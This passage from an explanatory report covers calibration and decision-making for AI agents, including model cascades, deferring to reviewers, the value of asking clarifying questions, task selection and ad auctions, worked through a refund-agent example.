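| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the difference worked better than predicting correctness on four benchmarks and equally well on the fifth, as the rule e − p > c suggests. But plain token certainty beat both on two benchmarks, so an untrained score is a sensible baseline.

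Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard then simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only whether the current model was right. It no longer helped when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong.

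A cascade doesn't work if the small model's confidence score hardly varies. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work. A cascade of Claude models matched the large model's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) at 76% lower cost. The small Gemini model gave nearly the same high confidence for every decision, so its scores provided little basis for choosing which cases to escalate, and the cascade lost accuracy.

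### What calibration adds to a cascade

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) attributes most of a cascade's savings to calibration. The test used 75,000 labelled search queries from a company's photo management system. A 4-billion-parameter model extracted details such as the camera and lens from each query, and a 12-billion-parameter model took over when the first was uncertain. Isotonic regression converted the small model's uncertainty into an error probability and reduced its ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31% less than using only the large model, and that its F1 score (a measure of extraction accuracy) was 0.91 instead of 0.93.

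Isotonic regression can't explain this saving because it never reverses the order of two cases, so apart from ties, a well-placed cut-off on the raw uncertainty would escalate the same queries. One of Kotte's comparison methods used the raw uncertainty and cost 5% more at the same F1 score, but it also chose its cut-off differently. The large model was almost as accurate on the escalated queries as on all queries (0.928 against 0.932), so the first model's confidence was enough here, provided the cut-off was right.

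The 31% saving is also too high for a cascade that runs the small model first. Kotte reports an average cost of 2.08 per query, where the small model costs 1 and the large model costs 3.02. The formula behind this figure counts only one model per query, which implies that about 53% of queries went to the large model. But the small model has to process those queries too, since its output supplies the uncertainty. Including that work raises the average to about 2.6, only about 13% less than using the large model for every query.

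In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), calibrated confidence was better than uncalibrated confidence for routing questions between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whatever share of the questions stayed with the small model. Calibration must have changed the order of the questions, because stretching a single scale would have left the same questions with the small model at any given share. Calibration made little difference in the paper's image experiment, where the small model was already well calibrated.

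A company that wants a guarantee can get one without calibrated scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sets the cut-off by limiting how often the local model keeps and wrongly answers a question that the stronger model would have got right. Only these questions can make the cascade less accurate than sending everything to the stronger model. Conformal risk control, described in the previous section, can provide such a limit. With 399 graded requests and a limit of 2%, the shop would choose the lowest cut-off that leaves at most 7 such cases, since (7 + 1)/400 = 0.02.

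*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, 2026) uses a related method for multiple-choice questions. The small model keeps every option that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and the cascade accepts its answer only if one option remains. This also guarantees a minimum accuracy. On 18 benchmarks, the method beat the best tuned confidence cut-off for most combinations of model family and benchmark.

### One output, three possible actions

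*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 2.0% on a public leaderboard for a decision model that works like the Chinese models in the previous section. The paper describes a policy of acting on the most likely option if its probability reaches a cut-off and deferring otherwise. The user can change this cut-off without retraining, unlike a learned "I don't know" answer. But even perfect calibration supplies only p, and the right cut-off depends on how often the clerks are right. With c = 0.1, it should be 0.85 for requests that clerks get right 95% of the time and 0.6 for those they get right 70% of the time.

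*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) shows how much can depend on how such a model represents its uncertainty. Porcedda tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, on 365 true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known. When Jev chose between "True" and "False", its probabilities were off by 0.236 on average. When it rated the same statements on a ten-step scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true", the average of its rating was off by 0.114.

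Porcedda explains the gap by supposing that Jev assigns some probability to a third state, "uncertain", which disappears when it has only two options. A curve fitted to the two kinds of answer can undo this distortion, and reduces the average error of the true-or-false probabilities to 0.120.

In Porcedda's example, an agent can act as if a statement is true, act as if it is false, or defer. The penalty is 100 for a wrong action and 45 for deferring. Jev's raw probability for "True" is 0.632, which the correction lowers to 0.400. The third version keeps the uncertain part separate and gives a range from 0.400 to 0.767. The table shows the worst case for this range.

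| Representation | Act as if true | Act as if false | Defer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability, 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| Corrected probability, 0.400 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| Range, 0.400 to 0.767 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The first two rows differ because of calibration. With these costs, deferring is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. The raw and corrected probabilities fall on opposite sides of that range, so the correction reverses the action, even though any strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking.

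Deferring has the lowest expected loss in the last row because the agent now guards against the worst probability in the range, not because it has a better estimate. The lower end of the range is the corrected probability, so if the correction is accurate, deferring has an expected loss 5 higher than acting as if the statement is false. The range is a reasonable precaution if the correction might be wrong for this kind of case, but it isn't evidence that the true probability is higher. Porcedda notes that the hidden third state is an interpretation of Jev's answers, not an established fact about how Jev works.

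### When the reviewer sees the probability

So far the reviewer has decided without seeing the model's probability. Many systems show it, and its usefulness then depends on what else the reviewer knows. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reviewers who have information beyond the model's from those who don't, who should simply act on a calibrated probability. Studies going back to the 1950s have found that people given the same information as a statistical model tend to do worse than the model on average. When the reviewer has no extra information, e is therefore usually below p and handing over the case lowers accuracy, though an organisation may still want a person to decide for reasons of liability.

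A perfectly calibrated probability can mislead a reviewer who knows more than the model. Suppose the agent gives each kettle request in a group a 0.85 probability of being due a refund, and 85% of them are. The clerk can also see the courier's records, which the agent can't. Half of the requests have a damage report. Refunds are due on all of these and on 70% of the rest. At the threshold of 0.8, a clerk who trusts the 0.85 pays everyone and loses, on average, $75 × 0.10 = $7.50 on each request without a report. This is grouping loss again, but here the clerk already has the missing information.

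Telling the clerk to adjust the number isn't a complete solution. If the clerk lowers it because the photograph looks suspicious, and the agent has already taken the photograph into account, the same evidence counts twice. Hullman and colleagues argue that the ideal probability is right given both the model's prediction and the person's, a property called multicalibration. If h is the person's own prediction, m the model's and s the probability displayed, then

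Pr(Y = 1 | h, m, s) = s.

To approximate this, the shop could have clerks record a provisional decision before they see any number. Suppose that among requests the agent scores at 0.85, refunds are due on 95% of those the clerk would pay and 65% of those the clerk would refuse. Displaying 0.95 for the first group and 0.65 for the second leads the clerk to the right action in both, while displaying 0.85 for all of them leads the clerk to pay both groups and lose $75 × 0.15 = $11.25 on each request in the second. This method requires more labelled data, because every combination of score and provisional decision needs its own graded cases.

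Showing reviewers a probability can also change how accurate they are. Verma and Nalisnick cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI systems misled even initially confident physicians into wrong diagnoses. A shop that estimated e from clerks working alone should measure it again once they can see the agent's score.

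## Gathering information before acting

Before the refund agent pays or refuses, it can often learn more by asking the customer for another photograph or looking up the courier's records. Both take time or money, so the agent has to decide whether the answer is likely to be worth it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, 1961) and *Information Value Theory* (Ronald Howard, 1966) set out the theory behind this decision.

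The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something, compared with deciding now. Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to each possible state θ of the world, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a in that state. The best the agent can expect if it acts now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a).

If it asks question q and receives answer y, it revises its probabilities to b_y and chooses again. The value of the question is therefore

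VoI(q) = Σ_y Pr(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

and the agent should ask if this is more than the question costs.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a well-known proof that the value of information, before subtracting the cost of asking, is never negative. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are right, that it revises them by Bayes' rule, and that asking doesn't change which actions are available. Under these assumptions, the agent can't expect to do worse by asking, because it can ignore the answer. A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does.

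### A check that settles the matter

The simplest case is a check that reveals for certain whether an action is right. Suppose the action gains g if it is right and loses l if it is wrong, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the action is right with probability p, an agent that must decide now can expect the larger of pg − (1 − p)l and 0. An agent that checks first acts only when the action is right, so it can expect pg. The difference is

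value of perfect information = pg − max(pg − (1 − p)l, 0) = min(pg, (1 − p)l).

Below the decision threshold, the agent would not act without the check, so the check is worth the expected gain the agent would otherwise miss, pg. Above the threshold, the agent would act, so the check is worth the expected loss the agent would otherwise suffer, (1 − p)l. Since pg rises with p and (1 − p)l falls, the check is most valuable where they are equal, at the decision threshold p = l / (g + l).

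The threshold for the shop's $135 coffee grinder is 0.9. If we measure in units of $15, which is what handling a complaint costs, then g = 1 and l = 9. Suppose that calling the courier costs $4.50, or 0.3 units, and settles whether the refund is due.

| Probability that the refund is due | Best action without checking | Value of checking | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Refuse | 0.20 | −0.10 |
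| 0.50 | Refuse | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | Refuse | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | Either | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | Pay | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | Pay | 0.27 | −0.03 |

Checking the requests in order of confidence, lowest first, would start with the one at 0.20, where a check is worth the least. Checking those closest to the 0.9 threshold first would put the request at 0.95 ahead of the one at 0.50, even though checking it is worth slightly less. This is because the value of a check falls nine times as fast above the threshold as below it as confidence moves away from the threshold.

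Ranking cases by confidence works for choosing which to check if every case is on the same side of the threshold. In the earlier example, the shop's clerks checked the 50 lowest-scoring of 400 decisions, all of which the agent was going to carry out. Each check was therefore worth (1 − p)l, which is highest for the least certain decision.

Suppose the agent gives a grinder request a probability of 0.97 when the true figure is 0.85. At 0.97, the expected gain is 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70 from paying at once and 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67 from checking first, so the agent pays. At the true figure, paying at once loses 0.50 on average, while checking first would gain 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. The error therefore costs 1.05 units, or $15.75 per request. Of this, 0.50 is the loss from paying a refund that the agent should have refused if it could not check. The other 0.55 is the net gain it missed by skipping a check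 that was worth 0.85 and cost 0.30.

For grinders alone, the shop could prevent this without calibrated scores. Checking is worthwhile when p is between c/g and 1 − c/l, where c is the cost of the check. For grinders, that range is 0.30 to 0.967, and two cut-offs fitted to the raw scores would select the same requests. But the upper limit is 0.925 for the $60 kettle and 0.997 for the $1,485 espresso machine, so a shop with many prices again needs correct probabilities over a range.

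### Answers that leave some doubt

Most questions don't settle the matter. Suppose that 90% of customers who are due a refund on a grinder can send a second photograph that shows the damage, and so can 30% of those who are not. If the agent starts at 0.85, a good photograph raises the probability to 0.94 and it pays. Without one, the probability drops to 0.45 and it refuses. Since it would have refused without asking, the question is worth

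0.85 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.36.

If the agent starts with a probability of 0.60, a good photograph raises it only to 0.82. The agent will refuse no matter what the customer sends, so asking for a photograph has no value.

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and with two possible outcomes it is highest when each has a probability of 0.5. By this measure, the photograph is more useful at 0.60, where it removes 0.29 bits on average, than at 0.85, where it removes 0.17. According to *Information Systems in Management Science*, Andrew Vazsonyi showed by example in 1979 that information that removes more uncertainty is not always more valuable.

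A question that is worthless alone can be useful when combined with another. Suppose the courier's report is as informative as the photograph and independent of it. If both are favourable, the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.93 and the agent pays. Together they are worth 0.16 units, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would ask for neither, because each is worth nothing alone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which looks one question ahead because longer plans take too much computation.

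### Which question to ask, and whether to ask it

If the agent is going to ask exactly one question and all the candidate questions are equally burdensome to ask, it only needs to rank them by value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this approach to Rao and Daumé (2018), who ranked clarification questions by expected value of perfect information. A model could in principle learn such a ranking from past conversations without producing a calibrated probability.

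An agent needs more than a ranking to decide whether to ask a question at all, because it has to weigh the value of the best question against the time and effort of asking it. It makes the same comparison after each answer to decide whether to stop. Doubling every estimated value would not change which question ranks first, but it would make the agent ask too many questions.

Current models have trouble even with the ranking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning passengers to vehicles, with some of the facts withheld. A simulated operator knew these facts but answered only questions about specific objects. An optimisation program valued each fact by finding the plan with the smallest worst-case loss for someone who doesn't know whether the fact holds. That loss is the fact's value, and computing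 it requires no probabilities.

In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best blend. Learning that price therefore had no value to an agent that knew the other facts. The price of maltose did change the best blend, so it was worth asking about.

The study paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. This small difference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Rescaling confidence scores wouldn't help with this, because the models were choosing the wrong questions.

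The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In one task, learning a vehicle's early return time was worth 0.353 to an agent that knew none of the other hidden facts and 0.007 to one that knew them all, on a scale where 1 is the loss from an unworkable plan. Learning of a limit on passengers' travel time was worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. An agent that ranks its questions therefore has to update the ranking after every answer.

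### Training models to ask informative questions

Several groups have trained models to ask better questions by rewarding information gain. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on questions about financial tables. In a typical ambiguous case, the user asks for an amount without giving the year, and the table covers two years. A separate model that stayed fixed during training computed the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply to the clarifying question. The reward for the clarifying question was how much the reply raised the logarithm of that probability.

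This reward teaches a model what to ask, but it gives no signal when the model doesn't ask. The researchers therefore added a second reward for deciding whether to ask. The model received 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, -0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for not asking about a clear one.

| Training rewards besides answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality after asking (F1) |
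|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.768 |
| Information gain only | 17% | 4% | 0.733 |
| Reward for deciding to ask only | 76% | 17% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.657 |

The table shows that choosing a question and deciding whether to ask are largely separate skills. Without the second reward, the model rarely asked questions, though the ones it did ask were still useful. It asked fairly often without the information-gain reward, but its questions helped less.

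The second reward also has an implicit cut-off. Taken alone, it favours asking whenever the probability q that the question is ambiguous is above one third. Asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average and not asking earns −0.3q, and the two are equal at q = 1/3. This cut-off is the same whether a wrong answer would cost one dollar or a million dollars.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward on tasks closer to the shop's. The test environment, τ-Bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. After an agent calls a piece of software, a separate small model decides whether to ask the customer a question. In training, the small model's reward for asking was the increase in the average log probability of the customer's true goal, and its reward for not asking was zero.

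The average share of tasks completed across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model with nearly five times as many parameters asked twice as many questions and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. When the researchers forced the trained model to ask more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because long conversations distracted the agent.

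The main objection to information gain is that it ignores the stakes. Under Deng and colleagues' reward, questions that reveal the same amount about the customer's goal earn the same reward, whether a mistake would cost $15 or $1,485. They leave it to the agent or a separate controller to decide whether the expected benefit justifies bothering the user.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals the value of information for an agent whose only payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. That payoff suits a forecaster who is scored this way, but it leaves out the payoffs of a shop that must either pay or refuse.

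They also compared the two in experiments. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list five things the user might mean, weight them by plausibility, and simulate the user's reply to each candidate question under each meaning. It then estimates how much each question would improve the final answer, and asks one only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. Two alternatives used the same list of meanings. One maximised information gain minus this penalty, and the other asked until entropy fell below a tuned cut-off. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4 mini, the alternatives gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

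REVOIR needed fewer questions than the information-gain version but was only slightly more accurate. With a smaller Llama model, REVOIR's best average correctness was 0.55, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information-gain version stayed just below 0.54 even when it asked up to nine.

When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered immediately and relied on the correction, because a correctable mistake does less harm and there is less benefit in preventing it. It used 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation to reach a correctness of 0.57, while the information-gain version used 6.9 to reach 0.58. A language model simulated all of these users, and real users may be less patient or less clear.

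### When the model supplies its own probabilities

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested whether an agent can use the value of information without any tuning. At each turn, their algorithm does the following:

1. It prompts the language model for a probability for each possible answer, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It has the model propose a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.
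3. For each question, it simulates the possible replies, has the model revise its probabilities after each one, and computes the value of the best action.
4. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking. If no question is worth its cost, it stops and acts.

The researchers used four tasks. In a guessing game, the agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying the right animal out of 100. In a medical version, it earned a reward of 10 for identifying the right disease out of 15. It also recommended flights to users with unknown preferences, and shopped online from requests the researchers had made vague. The comparison methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a cut-off. The researchers tuned the number of questions and the cut-off for each task and cost.

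Dong and colleagues report that the value-of-information method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though in some of those it scored slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 and the lower question cost, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing tasks combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off and 14.40 for always asking 20 questions. In the shopping task with the higher cost, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.54 for never asking.

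The clearest result comes from varying the penalty for asking a question. The table shows the combined score on the two guessing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence cut-off of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence cut-off of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
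| 0.10 | Confidence cut-off of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changed with the cost, so a cut-off tuned for one cost would be wrong for another. The value-of-information method adapted without tuning and performed best at the three lower costs, but at the highest cost it did worse than never asking. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs, so unless this result was due to chance, incorrect probabilities must have led it to overestimate what its questions were worth.

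Errors in the model's probabilities are a likely cause. Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less well calibrated for diseases, where ten times as much was at stake. They suggest better calibration would improve the method further, but didn't test this by recalibrating the probabilities.

Two conversations show why the stakes matter. In a medical case, the model's stated confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but its diagnosis was wrong. A confidence cut-off of 0.9 would have stopped there. The value-of-information method continued because a correct diagnosis was worth 10, so resolving the remaining uncertainty was worth up to (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, or 20 times the cost of a question. It reached the right diagnosis after 13 questions. In an animal game, the same method stopped after eight questions with the right animal, though the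 model's stated confidence was only 55%. The confidence cut-off would have required 17 questions. Because these two conversations were selected, they are little evidence of how often the method helps.

### Giving the agent calibrated probabilities

A developer can calibrate the probabilities and put them in the prompt instead of relying on the model's raw estimates. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this on three tasks.

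The first is a game with several boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent knows the probability for each box. It can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one, which multiplies its final reward by a discount γ below 1. If the most likely remaining box has probability q, guessing it is worth q. Checking it is worth

γ × (q + (1 − q) × V_rest),

where V_rest is the value of the game with that box removed. The agent should guess if q is at least this large.

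With two boxes left, V_rest is 1 because the prize must be in the other box, so the agent should guess when q is at least γ. Ding and colleagues give this as the general rule in their main text, but their proof shows it is exact only for two boxes. Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. Under the simple rule, the agent would check, since 0.5 is below 0.6. But if the first box is empty, the remaining game is worth only 0.6, so checking is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from guessing.

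Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the optimal policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering. This fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. A small model can therefore weigh costs against uncertainty if it receives the right probabilities and can reason first.

In the second task, the model answered factual questions and could first retrieve a document, again at the price of a discount γ. If it is right with probability p_direct without the document and p_doc with it, it should retrieve when

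γ × p_doc ≥ p_direct.

For example, with γ = 0.5 and p_doc = 0.6, the model should retrieve when its chance of being right unaided is 0.3 or less. The discount γ ranged from 0.1 to 0.65 across questions, so no single confidence cut-off would have worked for all of them.

In this comparison, the model's stated confidence was far too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.618. Fitting isotonic regression on separate questions with known answers reduced the error to 0.029. Always retrieving earned an average reward of 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226. When Ding and colleagues put the corrected probability in the prompt, the average reward was 0.293, compared with 0.283 without it. That gain is small, and because the comparison doesn't include a prompt with the uncorrected confidence, it's unclear how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from having any estimate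 at all.

The third task was to answer a question about a data file in an unknown format. The agent could test one feature of the format at a time, such as which character separates the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. Both actions reduced the final reward. File names gave hints about the format, and a small predictor learned from past files how likely each format was.

The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and gave one of them the predictor's probabilities in its prompt. That agent's average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the other. It often tried its code first when the penalty for running code was small, while the agent without the probabilities always ran a test first, no matter how small the penalty was. The improvement in reward was statistically significant only at the two settings where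 the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for running a test.

A simpler policy always ran the code first, using the predictor's information about the format. Its reward was statistically indistinguishable from that of the trained agent with probabilities at three of the four cost settings, but fell clearly behind when running code cost four times as much as a test. Weighing the probabilities case by case was therefore useful mainly because the costs varied.

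The researchers also replaced the predictor with worse ones. A noisy version and one that gave every format the same probability both led to an average reward of 0.251. Plain reinforcement learning earned 0.259 without any probabilities, so this result doesn't support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that imperfect probabilities are enough for meaningful gains. A predictor that gave wrong formats a probability of 95% lowered the reward much further, to 0.203. With this predictor, the agent ran its code 2.26 times per task instead of 1.46, because it kept trying formats that it should have tested first.

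## Allocating limited resources and choosing which tasks to attempt

Often there isn't enough time, money or staff for every case, so someone has to choose which ones to take. In the simplest version, there are k equal places, like the shop's 50 clerk checks or the seats on a training course. If every suitable case is worth the same, the best choice is the k cases most likely to be suitable, so only the order of the probabilities matters.

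*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies public agencies that fill places this way. An agency can screen a fraction α of the population and wants to reach the worst-off fraction β, such as the jobseekers who will be out of work longest. The paper measures the agency's success by the share of the worst-off group that it screens, with no penalty for screening other people.

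They prove that the agency should rank people by their probability of belonging to the worst-off group. Ranking by the predicted outcome can give a different order. Suppose the agency is looking for people who will be unemployed for over a year. One jobseeker will almost certainly need 11 months to find work, while another is equally likely to need 4 months or 16. The first has the longer expected wait (11 months against 10), but the second is much more likely to belong to the group.

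If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, the two orders agree, and the share of the worst-off that the agency reaches is

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β.

Here R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a fraction α of a standard normal distribution lies, and Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation √R² both fall below the given points. With an R² of 0.25, an agency that screens 20% of people to find the worst-off 20% reaches 44% of the worst-off. Raising R² to 0.45 would increase this to 54%, while screening 40% of people would increase it to 69%. The extra screening gains 2.4 times as much as the better predictions, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much.

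Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds the option of making the help itself more effective. Recalibrating the predictions without changing their order would not benefit the agency, because the same people would get the places.

### Prizes of different sizes

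Suppose an agent has time for only one of two tasks. Task A succeeds with probability 0.9 and pays $10, and task B succeeds with probability 0.5 and pays $20. Their expected payments are $9 and $10, so the agent should choose B.

If the agent's scores are 0.95 and 0.45 instead, their order is still correct, but the expected payments appear to be $9.50 and $9, and the agent chooses A. Multiplying both true probabilities by 0.8 gives $7.20 and $8, and the agent still chooses B. With v for the payment, B is the better choice when

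p_B / p_A > v_A / v_B.

The right side is 0.5. The true ratio on the left is 0.56, but the distorted scores lower it to 0.47. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so the agent needs only the correct ratio, or at least one on the correct side of 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from both probabilities would change the ratio and produce a tie at $8 each. Equal errors of that kind cancel when an agent compares its own accuracy with a clerk's, but not here.

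Tasks can also differ in length. If A takes one hour and B takes two, A earns $9 per hour and B only $5. An agent with many small tasks and a fixed number of hours can earn close to the maximum by starting with the tasks that have the highest expected payment per hour. To rank them this way, it also needs correct ratios between its time estimates. Agents that are good at tasks don't necessarily make good estimates. *BAGEN* (2026) compared agents' performance with their forecasts of what tasks would cost and whether they were feasible. On one set of search tasks, Claude Opus had the highest success rate, but Claude Sonnet estimated costs better. Across 20 combinations of model and environment, success rates correlated only weakly with accuracy in predicting feasibility (r ≈ 0.35).

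### Accepting or declining each task

An agent with no limit on the number of tasks it can take should accept every one that is worth its cost. Suppose attempting either task costs $9.50, and after that cost B gains $0.50 on average while A loses $0.50. The agent should attempt only B, but if it multiplies both probabilities of success by 0.8, it declines both tasks. This error did no harm when the tasks competed for one place, because it lowered both estimated payoffs in the same proportion, but here the agent compares each lowered payoff with a cost that stays at $9.50.

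An agent with an open budget therefore needs calibrated probabilities. It should accept a task when the task's probability of success is at least the cost divided by the payment, which is 0.95 for task A and 0.475 for task B. If every task had the same cost and payment, the agent could keep its miscalibrated scores and fit a single cut-off to them.

### Risk and benefit

A ranking also has to order options by the right quantity. Suppose a company can offer a discount to one of two customers. Without it, the first will leave with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4. The discount would lower these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.2, a reduction ten times as large for the second customer. If the company ranked customers by their risk of leaving, it would still choose the first, even if its risk estimates were perfectly calibrated.

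The quantity that matters is the treatment effect, the difference that the intervention makes:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and x is what the company knows about the customer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same customer, so estimating the effect usually requires an experiment that assigns the intervention at random.

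*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses a randomized experiment to study which students to remind about financial aid. Over two years, the City University of New York sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen students who hadn't yet renewed their applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only some of the students.

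Starting with students who had middling chances of filing did best, and choosing the most likely filers also did well. Choosing the least likely filers did very badly, though they might seem to need the reminder most. A simple model shows why the middle can be best. Suppose a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing, log(p / (1 − p)), enough to raise a probability of 37% to 43%. The same reminder raises a probability of 50% by about 6 percentage points, but one of 5% or 95% by only about 1.

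The researchers' direct estimates of each student's treatment effect were miscalibrated. Where the estimates for two groups differed by 10 points, the actual effects differed by roughly 5.5 to 8. The ranking was still useful, because reminding the half of students with the highest estimated effects would have achieved 68% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half. The best policy, which combined the students' probabilities of filing with a simple model of the effect, achieved about 75%.

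Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, explain why accurate effect sizes are often unnecessary. If a firm wants to send an offer to everyone it would make at least one percentage point more likely to buy, estimating a 3-point effect as 10 points doesn't change who gets the offer. They also argue that a model of outcomes alone can sometimes work as well as a model of effects for deciding whom to target. Their example uses data on about 14 million users from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of them. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect on each user. Another, trained only on users who hadn't seen the ad, predicted how likely each user was to buy without it. Targeting the users most likely to buy without the ad produced at least as many purchases as targeting those with the largest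 estimated effects, whatever share of users the firm targeted.

Ranking people by predicted outcome works when outcomes and effects rise together, and outcomes are easier to predict than effects. But the firm has to know whether to start with the highest or the lowest predictions. In New York, targeting likely filers also did well, while targeting unlikely filers, as organisations often do when they want to help people at risk, did much worse. Without an experiment, it would have been hard to know which group to target.

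Some organisations deliberately choose risk as their criterion. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that employment agencies often aim to help the people in greatest need, even if helping others would raise average employment more. For such an agency, the probability of being among the worst-off is the right quantity to rank people by.

### Sorting posts and bidding for ads

A website that sorts unpaid posts can use any scores that put them in a good order. Many ranking models learn by comparing items in the same list, so adding 5 to every score in that list wouldn't change the training loss. *MLPlatt* (2026) notes that such scores have meaning only relative to others in the same list.

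The ad auction in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) ranks ads by the advertiser's bid per click times the predicted probability of a click. An ad with a bid of $2 and a click probability of 3% is worth 6 cents per view, and one with a bid of $5 and a probability of 1% is worth 5 cents, so the first should win. If the model overestimates the second ad's probability at 1.3%, that ad's apparent value rises to 6.5 cents and it wins instead, even though the probabilities are still in the right order. Halving both probabilities would not change the winner, so this auction needs only the ratios between probabilities to be correct.

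An advertiser that pays for each view of its ad needs accurate click probabilities. If a click is worth $2 and the click probability is 3%, the advertiser should bid at most 6 cents for a view. If its model predicts 4% instead, it will bid 8 cents and may pay more than the view is worth.

These needs have shaped how companies train their models. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained to compare ads usually rank them better, but that most click models still learn from each ad's own clicks because this produces usable probabilities. The paper's method trains a model for both ranking and calibration, and the retailer Alibaba has used it for display ads since May 2022. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes another combined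 method that improved both the ranking and the click predictions of a model for YouTube Search.

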